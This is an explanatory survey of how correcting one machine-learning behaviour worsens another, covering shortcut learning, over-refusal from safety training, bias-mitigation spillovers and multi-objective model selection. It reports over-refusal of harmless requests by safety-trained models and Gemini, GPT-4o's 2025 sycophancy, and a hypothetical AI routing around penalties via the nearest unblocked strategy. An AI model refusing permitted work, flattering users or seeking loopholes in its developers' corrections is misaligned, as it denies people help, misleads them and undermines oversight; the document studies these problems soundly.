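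A program that chooses criteria cannot distinguish these two kinds of conflict by training more models. In either case, it may train a hundred models and find none that satisfies both criteria. It may then search forever for a calibrated score with balanced errors if it treats every failure as a shortage of data, or give up robustness because of its training method if it treats every failure as an impossibility. Telling the cases apart requires a proof or a measurement of the data, such as the distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

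## Why correcting one behaviour often worsens another

Developers correct a faulty model by adding a criterion, changing the training data or editing the model directly. Any of these corrections can make another behaviour worse. Sometimes the cause is mathematical, as when equalising two groups' error rates makes a positive label less reliable for one of them. A developer who knows the base rates can calculate that loss in advance.

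Other side effects are harder to foresee. A model that can no longer use one misleading cue may make more errors because of another. Two behaviours may depend on the same internal representations, so that changing one also changes the other. Or the criterion may be a poor measure of what the developer wanted, and training may improve the score while making the model worse at the intended task.

### Removing one shortcut of several

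The best controlled evidence comes from photographs with two shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. A model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training set, 95 per cent of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 per cent have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two cues are independent for a given type of car, so both match the car's type in 90.25 per cent of training images and neither does in 0.25 per cent.

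Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to whichever labelled group has the highest loss. For each method, they measured how much less accurate the model is than on the usual mix of images when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are.

| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix (%) | Background gap (points) | Object gap (points) | Gap when both mislead (points) |
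|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the background only, the background gap shrank by 10 points but the object gap more than doubled. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. Another method, which discards training images until the labelled groups are equal in size, did worse still, producing a background gap of 60.2 points when given only the object labels.

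Using both sets of labels reduced both gaps, but the background gap fell less than it did with background labels alone, and accuracy on the usual mix dropped by about 6 points. Even the one-label corrections reduced the gap when both cues mislead, so a developer who looked only at that last column would have approved them.

Methods that guess the labels from a briefly trained model had the same problem. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation images and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. Just Train Twice, one such method, widened the object gap when it used the model from the first pass and the background gap when it used the model from the second.

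### Why the other gap widens

A natural explanation is that the model replaces the cue it has lost with the next most useful one. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a gap can widen even without any replacement. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue has a salience $s$, the logarithm of the odds that it points to the correct label in training. The model adds up the evidence from the cues that it can still use:

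$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j.$$

The core is the feature that should decide the label, such as the car's shape. The formula applies to images where the core indicates the correct label. The model is correct exactly when $M$ is above zero.

A cue that is right 95 per cent of the time has a salience of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Suppose that the car's shape is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a salience of 2.20. The totals are then:

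| Photograph | Model uses both cues | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Without the background, the model gets the third row wrong, where before it was right. It gives the object no more weight than before, but the background is no longer there to outweigh the misleading object. A wider object gap therefore does not prove that the model relies more on the object, although Li and colleagues interpret it that way.

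The lowest total in each column rises from −3.69 to −0.75 to 2.20. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it may lower accuracy on other groups. Removing them all is unnecessary if the core outweighs the shortcuts that remain.

The theory covers training on edited images in which the removed cue varies at random. Group DRO does not work this way, but experiments with real networks mostly agree with the theory. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Training it to ignore both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts,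 removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

One of the theory's predictions failed in a test with four shortcuts. Groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, mostly on images where the core was unclear and the network had needed the shortcuts to get the right answer.

Given these results, it is risky for a procedure to choose between corrections by worst-group accuracy alone. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6 per cent on UrbanCars without group labels, against 28.4 per cent for ordinary training. Despite this large improvement, one of the two gaps could have widened, and the worst-group figure would not show it.

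### A watermark nobody planted

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they laid a similar watermark over every validation image, the accuracy of a common network fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tried, and even models trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were affected.

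Correcting a different shortcut seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. Networks often recognise objects by texture, so the researchers retrained one on images with altered textures. Its accuracy loss on altered textures fell from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which suggests the network was using it more. This is weak evidence, because the validation set has only 50 images per class and the difference amounts to three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.9 points instead of 25.4. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

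Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on top of one shared network. Each final layer learns from images altered in one way, such as by changing the background or adding a watermark. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles, and the system weights the final layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this cut the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7 per cent accuracy on the usual mix. On ImageNet, it reduced the loss from the watermark to 6.2 points and also improved the texture and background measures.

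Someone must specify how many shortcuts there are and of what types, though the method does not need a label for every image. No algorithm can do entirely without such information, because two explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which cue is reliable, and the data alone are not enough to determine which is right.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument that corrections can lead to new faults comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, developed it on the online reference site Arbital. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that aims to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for giving heroin, the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it plans research into a new one. Each penalty rules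 out the best plan but doesn't change why that plan scored well, so the AI's next choice tends to be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

The argument makes four assumptions about the optimiser and its surroundings. The system must choose actions for their consequences, or at least run a search in which something close to the blocked option satisfies the same criterion. The domain must be too rich to list every close alternative. In noughts and crosses one can check every square, so a ban on the centre square has no loopholes. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they value. Finally, the argument assumes that the AI grows more capable between corrections, which keeps bringing new options within its reach.

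UrbanCars meets the first condition only weakly. The network makes no plans, but training keeps any cue that lowers the loss, and the object and the background lower it for the same reason. It fails the other conditions because the designers planted two shortcuts and know the right answer for every image. This is why labelling both shortcuts works so well there. ImageNet is a richer domain, and researchers had used it for years before anyone reported the watermark.

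Developers of ordinary machine learning models often maximise a formula and then rule out its bad results one by one. For example, a developer who adds a fairness constraint to a loss keeps the original objective and excludes some of the models that score well on it. A commenter on the Arbital page may be right to object that nobody sensible would build an advanced AI this way, since such a design is hopeless for many other reasons too, but the method is common in ordinary machine learning.

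*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes having the system learn what the prohibitions have in common. A cleaning robot that has been told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, might infer that it should not break any vase. A reader of that post points out that a learner that prefers simple rules will find the intended rule only if it is the simplest one that fits. Language models do learn general rules from examples of what to refuse, but these rules are often too broad.

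### Refusal of harmless requests

Safety training commonly uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained a version of Llama 3 that hardly refused anything on such examples. They added about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model would learn to refuse only the harmful ones. But after training, it refused 95.75 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with none before.

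They attribute this to harmless wording in the harmful requests, which becomes a trigger for refusal. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video", and the safety data pairs those phrases with a refusal. The phrases are a shortcut, like the watermark on the cartons.

Xue and colleagues tested this by removing the harmful part of each training request. The retrained model refused 71.4 per cent of the resulting harmless requests, but only 45.4 per cent after they were rewritten to be less like the originals. When 248 harmless requests of this kind replaced the 22,000 ordinary ones in training, refusals of mathematics problems fell to 0.99 per cent. The model still refused 59.2 per cent of a harder set of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 16.8 per cent before any safety training. Well-matched examples therefore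 remove refusals of clearly harmless requests more easily than refusals of borderline ones.

These are small models given a crude form of safety training, and finished products are much less extreme. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 openly available language models, most of them small or a few years old. On one test, the share of harmless requests that a model refused ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent. This share had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts, refusing 0.80 per cent of harmless requests and complying with 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, with 40.70 and 11.70 per cent.

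A model can therefore be safe without refusing excessively. However, a comparison between models cannot show that training any one of them more strictly would have no side effects, because the developers of the better models may have had better data or taken more care.

Recent commercial systems show similarly mixed results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. Its more capable Fable models also have separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, especially those about hacking. Anthropic said the classifiers on Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses, but fewer than at Fable 5's launch. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of its benchmark tasks to an older model,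 mostly science questions. A separate classifier does not change the model's own behaviour, but its mistakes still affect people with harmless requests.

### Concepts that share internal representations

Over-refusal may arise partly from how a model represents requests internally. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 2 represents harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. The two kinds form visibly separate clusters at the thirteenth layer but overlap increasingly in later layers.

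The overlap matters because training changes parameters that both kinds of request use. Each training example has a gradient, which determines how the parameters will move when the model learns from it. Let $g_h$ be the average gradient for refusing harmful requests. For a harmless request that looks risky, let $g_r$ be the gradient that would teach the model to refuse it and $g_a$ the one that would teach it to answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful requests changes the log odds of refusing the harmless one, relative to answering it, by about

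$$\eta\,\langle g_r - g_a,\ g_h\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two gradients point in similar directions. Chen and colleagues found that $g_h$ was more similar to $g_r$ than to $g_a$, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests tends to learn to refuse the harmless ones too. The gradients are better evidence than the clusters, because the researchers judged the clusters' separation by eye from a two-dimensional plot.

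The effects of removing social bias from language models can spread in a similar way. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests four techniques on ten models. Two techniques subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one edits a few of its parameters, and one adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The study applies each technique to each model four times, targeting race, gender, religion and profession in turn, and measures how each of the 160 interventions affects all four dimensions.

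They used StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. The language score (LMS) is the percentage of items where the model prefers at least one of the meaningful continuations to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards both qualities:

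$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}.$$

The combined score for the targeted dimension improved significantly in 33 of 160 interventions (20.6 per cent). The score for untargeted dimensions worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5 per cent). On average, targeting bias about professions lowered the professions score by 3.16 points, and targeting racial bias lowered the race score by 3.20.

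The combined score can fall even when a model prefers stereotypes less often. Suppose a model starts with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, for a combined score of 72. If an intervention lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2. Some of the damage that Chand and colleagues report is of this kind, since seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and the smaller ones generally lost the most.

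The study also tested only models with one to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The religion category, where spillovers were largest, has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its percentages by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned whether StereoSet's items always describe harmful stereotypes. They conclude that the interventions significantly worsened overall utility in "the majority of experimental runs", but the 31.5 per cent figure does not support this. The majority of runs may have harmed at least one dimension, but they do not report that count.

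The researchers attribute the spillovers to concepts such as race and religion having overlapping representations. This is plausible, since texts often mention the two together, but they did not test it against the simpler possibility that any rough edit harms a small model. Removing a random direction of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The results do show that a score for the targeted bias is a poor guide to an edit's overall effect.

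### Optimising a stand-in

A criterion can also cause side effects because it measures the wrong thing, or only part of the right one. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on a specified metric while harming the broader requirement or the task itself. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is useless but perfectly robust by one measure, because no adversary can change its output.

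Luz de Araujo and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on fairness, robustness and similar requirements, chosen from the most cited ones published between 2018 and mid-2023. Sixty-two of them tried to improve a metric, and 16 of those did not analyse whether the improvement harmed other metrics or particular aspects of the task. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric, and only one gave concrete advice. Because the researchers counted precautions rather than failures, the survey doesn't measure how common specification overfitting is. But the results suggest that a program that learned from this literature how to choose criteria would find little in it about when to stop optimising one.

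In the survey, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act, which relies on technical standards to decide whether a system complies. In their reading, the Act assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to satisfy the metric will not harm the system overall. The experiments on shortcuts and bias are evidence against the second assumption.

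OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product. The updated model, released on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

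For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If the ratings are added with weight $w$ and the main signal stays the same, training favours the flattering answer when $0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w$, that is, when $w > 0.5$.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the evaluation and trial results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the reward's flaws. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the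 effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Google had a comparable failure in February 2024, when it paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app three weeks after launch. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by a Google senior vice president, gives two causes. Developers had tuned the system to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players, but it also did so where a range was plainly wrong, as in some historical scenes. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts. "Show a range of people" was a reasonable substitute for "work well for users everywhere" on the requests the developers had in mind, but it failed on others. A criterion that measured only the variety of the images would have given the inaccurate historical scenes high scores.

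### What limits side effects

One remedy is to penalise a model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared this with six other methods. In one experiment they trained a small language model to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects, which it otherwise does. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour with which to protect the rest of the model. The penalty method minimises

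$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the new task and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on the protective examples have moved from those of the original model. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its old behaviour.

Mixing the 300 examples into the training data did not prevent the harm from spreading, and giving them more weight prevented it only by making the model learn less of the task. The penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers both made better use of the same examples, but no method removed the trade-off. The penalty also preserves the original model's behaviour on those examples, including its faults, so it suits a model that was sound apart from the behaviour being corrected.

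Another approach changes the direction of the training step. Chen and colleagues take the gradient for answering harmless requests that look risky and remove the part that lies along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients. They also push the two kinds of request apart inside the network. Together, these changes reduced over-refusal by up to 14 per cent more, in relative terms, than the next best method, with no loss of safety. The approach requires training data already sorted into harmful requests, plainly harmless ones and harmless ones that look risky.

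Developers can also test more behaviours than the one they mean to correct. Chand and colleagues recommend this for bias, and OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process after the GPT-4o failure. A procedure that chooses criteria automatically could run such tests after every correction and reject corrections that worsen other behaviours too much, but the tests would cover only behaviours that someone had thought to include.

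Protective examples have the same weakness. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic questions in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model became more inclined to agree with users who were wrong about arithmetic and, to a lesser degree, about capital cities and medicine. Examples that corrected users about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers to the kind of arithmetic question it had trained on. Only examples that corrected users on that kind of question stopped it, and to supply them a developer would have to foresee where the side effect will appear.

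## What multi-objective optimisation can and cannot settle

A developer who tracks several behaviours will usually end up with models that are better in one respect and worse in another. Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics for comparing such models. It can find models that do well on several criteria and rule out some of the others, but it cannot identify the best of those that remain until someone adds a rule for trading one criterion against another.

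### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other available model dominates. Suppose a county can choose among three risk tools:

| Tool | Error (%) | Fairness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 16 | 12 |
| C | 21 | 3 |

All three tools are on the front, because switching from one to another improves one number and worsens the other. If a supplier offered a fourth tool with an error of 18 and a gap of 14, the county could reject it because B is better on both. But as Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, nobody can rank two models on the front without knowing how important each criterion is.

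Ruling out dominated models has legal uses. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) notes that a discrimination case may depend on whether an organisation could have met its goals with less inequality. The paper derives the front over all possible rules for a yes-or-no decision. The front's position depends on the population, the value of each outcome to the organisation and to the people affected, and the chosen fairness score, but not on the training algorithm. A claimant with good estimates of how the predicted probabilities are distributed in each group could therefore show, without knowing how the organisation built its model, that a better rule exists.

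Being on the front is still only a weak reason to choose a rule, because the front can include rules that few people would call fair. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rules apply a separate threshold to each group, and that under some fairness scores these rules may accept the people below a threshold instead of those above it. For example, a lender's rule on the front could lower one group's unusually high repayment rate by turning away its most reliable applicants.

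Dominance also depends on which criteria are included. For example, suppose one tool has error rates of 10 and 14 per cent for two groups of equal size, and another has 16 per cent for both. If the criteria are overall error and the gap between the groups, the tools score (12, 4) and (16, 0), and neither dominates. If the criteria are the two groups' error rates, the first tool dominates because its error rate is lower for both groups.

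Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, found that classifiers they trained on American employment data with a penalty for unfairness were off the Pareto front of men's and women's losses. A different model could therefore have lowered the loss for one sex without raising it for the other. Their method, BADR, searches only that front and returns the model that does best on a fairness metric. The software offers seven metrics and accepts others, but the user has to pick one.

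### Weighted sums, caps and worst values

Scalarisation turns several criteria into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

$$w \times \text{error} + (1-w) \times \text{gap}.$$

With equal weights, A, B and C score 15, 14 and 12, so C has the lowest score. If the gap counts half as much as the error, the scores are proportional to 20, 22 and 22.5, and A has the lowest. A developer can make this change by accident, because equalised odds involves two gaps, which a program may add or average. Averaging instead of adding halves the gap term and changes the choice from C to A, without any change in the developer's view of fairness.

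A developer can try many weights instead of fixing one. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) varies a fairness weight from 0 to 1 to show decision makers and the people affected which trade-offs are attainable. In the county's case, this would miss tool B. B loses to A whenever $w$ is above 4/7 (0.571) and to C whenever $w$ is below 9/14 (0.643). Every possible $w$ meets at least one of these conditions, so no weighted sum selects B. On a graph of gap against error, B lies above the straight line from A to C, which has a gap of 10.7 at an error of 16.

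Weighted sums can reach or come arbitrarily close to every point on the front if every loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and at least one is strictly convex, according to a theorem that Tanji and colleagues use. Many simple models meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Evolutionary algorithms can explore fronts of any shape, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that they scale poorly to large networks, so most fairness work on such networks uses weighted sums. That work may well miss compromises like B.

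Whether the county should regret losing B depends on whether it accepts random decisions. If it tossed a fair coin for each defendant to choose between A and C, the expected error would be 15.5 per cent and the gap, measured as a difference in rates, would be at most 11.5 points, so the coin toss dominates B. But it would treat identical defendants differently for no reason, and a court might prefer B on that ground.

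Capping one criterion and optimising the other avoids the problem. A cap of 12 per cent on error leaves only A. A cap of 16 admits B, which has a smaller gap than A, and a cap of 21 admits C. A suitable cap can select any tool on the front, but somebody has to set it. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unrealistic to expect developers to know reasonable limits in advance, because what is attainable depends heavily on the data and the model.

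Minimax selection picks the model whose worst value is smallest. Worst-group training applies the same rule to the losses of different groups. The worst values for A, B and C are 20, 16 and 21, so the rule picks B. It has no explicit weights, but it treats a point of error as equal to a point of gap. It picks C if the gap values are doubled and A if they are halved.

### Reaching the front with gradients

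Training lowers a loss by taking small steps against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With several losses, a step that lowers one may raise another. Sener and Koltun adapted a remedy called multiple-gradient descent, which Désidéri had published in 2012, to networks with millions of parameters. At each step the method looks for the weighted average of the gradients $g_i$ that has the smallest length:

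$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

If that length is above zero, a small enough step against the average lowers every loss. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two losses, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 1), and a step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give an average of (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses by the same amount.

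If the length is zero, the method stops at what Sener and Koltun call a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are smooth, every model on the front is Pareto stationary, but some Pareto stationary points are not on the front.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) gives an equivalent description, in which each step maximises the smallest improvement among the losses. Each improvement is measured in the units of its loss, so scale matters here too. If the developer multiplies the second loss in the example by one half, the next step lowers that loss, in its original units, twice as fast as the first loss. Scaling down a loss therefore gives it more influence, whereas in a weighted sum it would have less.

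Sener and Koltun tested the method on images of two overlapping digits. A single network trained this way read the digits with 97.3 and 95.9 per cent accuracy, as well as two separate networks did, while training on an equally weighted sum gave 96.5 and 95.0 per cent. When a network had to recognise 40 attributes of faces, the method's average error was 8.25 per cent, compared with 9.62 per cent for equal weights. These tasks share the network's limited capacity, but a model could get all of them right. The results are good evidence that better optimisation can remove avoidable trade-offs. They provide little evidence about criteria such as calibration and balanced errors, which conflict however large the network is.

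Later methods try to learn the whole Pareto front in one training run. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) tests one such method, MOSEL, on the trade-off between classification error and the gap in true positive rates. For 25 evenly spaced preferences between the two, MOSEL matched or beat the earlier method COSMOS on the number of Pareto-optimal models and on hypervolume. COSMOS's front shrank almost to nothing on a dataset of faces.

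Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that a front dominates, up to a chosen reference point. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses it to compare fronts and explains that a larger area usually means a wider range of trade-offs and a front closer to the true one. With a reference point of (25, 25), the county's three tools cover an area of 183, and 40 of that comes from B alone. A search that maximises hypervolume therefore favours keeping B, but hypervolume scores the tools as a set and does not help anyone choose between them.

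### Guarding against every mixture

Sometimes developers don't know the right weights, or the people affected disagree about them. Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, propose training for the least favourable weights:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k(h).$$

Here $h$ is the model, the $L_k$ are its losses, and $\Lambda$ is the set of weightings the developer wants to guard against. Training alternates between changing the model to lower the weighted loss and shifting weight towards the highest losses. If the losses are convex, the model averaged over many steps approaches the solution. If that solution is unique, it lies on the Pareto front.

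If $\Lambda$ contains every weighting, the least favourable one puts all the weight on the largest loss, so the rule reduces to minimax and picks B. No weighting gives B a score above 16, whereas A can score 20 and C can score 21. Choosing B protects the county against those higher scores, even though every weighting ranks A or C ahead of it. A narrower $\Lambda$ can change the choice. If everyone agrees that error deserves between 50 and 60 per cent of the weight, the worst scores are 15, 14.4 and 13.8 for A, B and C respectively, and the rule picks C.

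Reducing the largest of several losses can make another much worse. Cortes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data. Compared with weighting the losses equally, their method cut one measure of prediction error, the hinge loss, from 0.914 to 0.389, but raised another, the 1-norm loss, from 0.153 to 0.845. The largest of the four losses they report therefore fell only from 0.914 to 0.845. The model did rank people better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.884 instead of 0.809, although it was not trained to do so. Cortes and colleagues mention COMPAS as a case where interest groups want different losses, but they tested only losses that measure prediction, not a fairness criterion.

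The method also needs losses of comparable size, which is why Cortes and colleagues normalise them first. *Robust Multi Task Learning with Excess Risks* shows that a common scale may not be enough. If one task has noisy labels, its loss cannot fall below a floor, and a method that equalises the raw losses will sacrifice performance on the other task. The proposed remedy is to compare how far each loss is above its own floor. Suppose that 10 points of the county's error are unavoidable. The three tools then score (0, 20), (6, 12) and (11, 3), and minimax selects C instead of B. This result depends on an estimate of the floor, which developers can rarely calculate exactly.

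Adding criteria as a precaution weakens statistical guarantees unless the amount of training data also grows. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) discusses a guarantee whose error term grows with $\sqrt{N/n}$, for $N$ objectives and $n$ training cases. To keep the same guarantee with ten criteria instead of two, a developer would need five times as much data.

### Rules that pick a point without weights

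Some rules are meant to choose a model from the front without anyone supplying weights. One combines the best value of each criterion into an ideal point, here (10, 3), and picks the nearest model. The distances for A, B and C are 17, 10.8 and 11, so B narrowly wins. If the gap counted 3 per cent more, C would win. Dividing each criterion by its range on the front removes the effect of units, and B then wins more clearly, with a distance of 0.76 against 1 for each of the others.

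Another rule is to choose a knee, a model from which moving either way along the front improves one criterion a little and worsens the other a lot. The knee is commonly defined as the model farthest below the straight line between the two ends of the front. B is above that line, so this front has no knee. Changing the units of either criterion does not affect the result, but changing the formula can. Training penalties sometimes use the square of a gap, and the squared gaps here are 400, 144 and 9. At B's error the line is now at 187, so B is below it and becomes the knee. A weighted sum can now pick B too, since error plus 0.03 times the squared gap gives 22, 20.3 and 21.3, which is lowest for B.

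John Nash's bargaining solution treats the criteria as parties to a negotiation. It measures each party's gain over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree, and picks the option with the largest product of gains. If the fallback combines the worst values on the front, an error of 21 and a gap of 20, the products for A, B and C are 0, 40 and 0, so B wins. Doubling the gap's scale doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. Changing the fallback, however, can change the winner. If the fallback is the county's current tool, with an error of 30 and a gap of 22, the products are 40, 140 and 171, and C wins. If the current tool instead has an error of 22 and a gap of 40, they are 240, 168 and 37, and A wins.

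A further weakness of these rules is that a useless tool can be on the front. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants reoffend, and someone adds a tool D that labels everybody low risk. It has an error of 30 per cent and no gap in selection or error rates, so it is on the front.

| Rule | A, B and C | Gap halved | Gap doubled | D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | C | A | C | C |
| Smallest worst value | B | A | C | B |
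| Nearest to ideal point | B | B | C | C |
| Nearest, after dividing by range | B | B | B | C |
| Knee | none | none | none | C |
| Nash, from worst values | B | B | B | C |

Adding D changes which model each of the three unit-independent rules selects, because D widens the range of values on the front. The county would then buy C instead of B because of a model it would never use. One of the conditions in Arrow's theorem on collective choice rules out this kind of dependence. Excluding useless models beforehand would help, but somebody would have to decide how much error makes a model useless.

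### Automated searches for fairer models

A useless predictor like D plays a part in Fair-AutoML, a system that Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) present in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*. The user supplies a biased model and a fairness metric, and the system searches for a replacement that minimises

$$\beta \times \text{bias} + (1-\beta) \times \text{error}.$$

The system sets $\beta$ itself, starting at the value where the biased model has the same cost as a constant predictor, which gives everyone the more common label. If A is the biased model and D the constant predictor, $\beta$ starts at 0.5, where both have a cost of 15. Each time the search finds a model that beats the constant predictor, the system raises $\beta$ by 0.05. After several consecutive failures, it lowers $\beta$ by 0.05 and keeps it there.

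This automates the choice of weight but not the judgement about how much fairness should count. If half the defendants reoffended instead of 30 per cent, the constant predictor's error would be 50 per cent and $\beta$ would start at 0.67 for the same tool A. It is hard to see why fairness should count for more just because reoffending is more common.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Fair-AutoML on 16 models from Kaggle with four fairness metrics, which gives 64 cases. It repaired 60 of them, compared with 44 for the best rival method and 28 for an AutoML system that ignores fairness. To count as repaired, a model only had to achieve a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than overwriting a random share of its predictions would, which is an easy standard to meet. One random forest, trained on data about the *Titanic*'s passengers, counted as repaired for demographic parity when its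 gap fell by 57 points and its accuracy fell by 13. By a stricter test, Fair-AutoML beat every other method in 19 cases.

Each run optimises only the metric it is given. In one test on bank customers, the version optimised for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap by 5.1 points but widened the gap in true positive rates.

Averaging several metrics does not prevent such losses either. In Simões and Correia's experiments, the area between the groups' ROC curves grew by 7.6 and 5.1 per cent on two of the three datasets, while the other two metrics in the average improved. On credit card data, the demographic parity gap shrank by 30 per cent, but the true positive rate, which they used as a safeguard, fell by 29 per cent.

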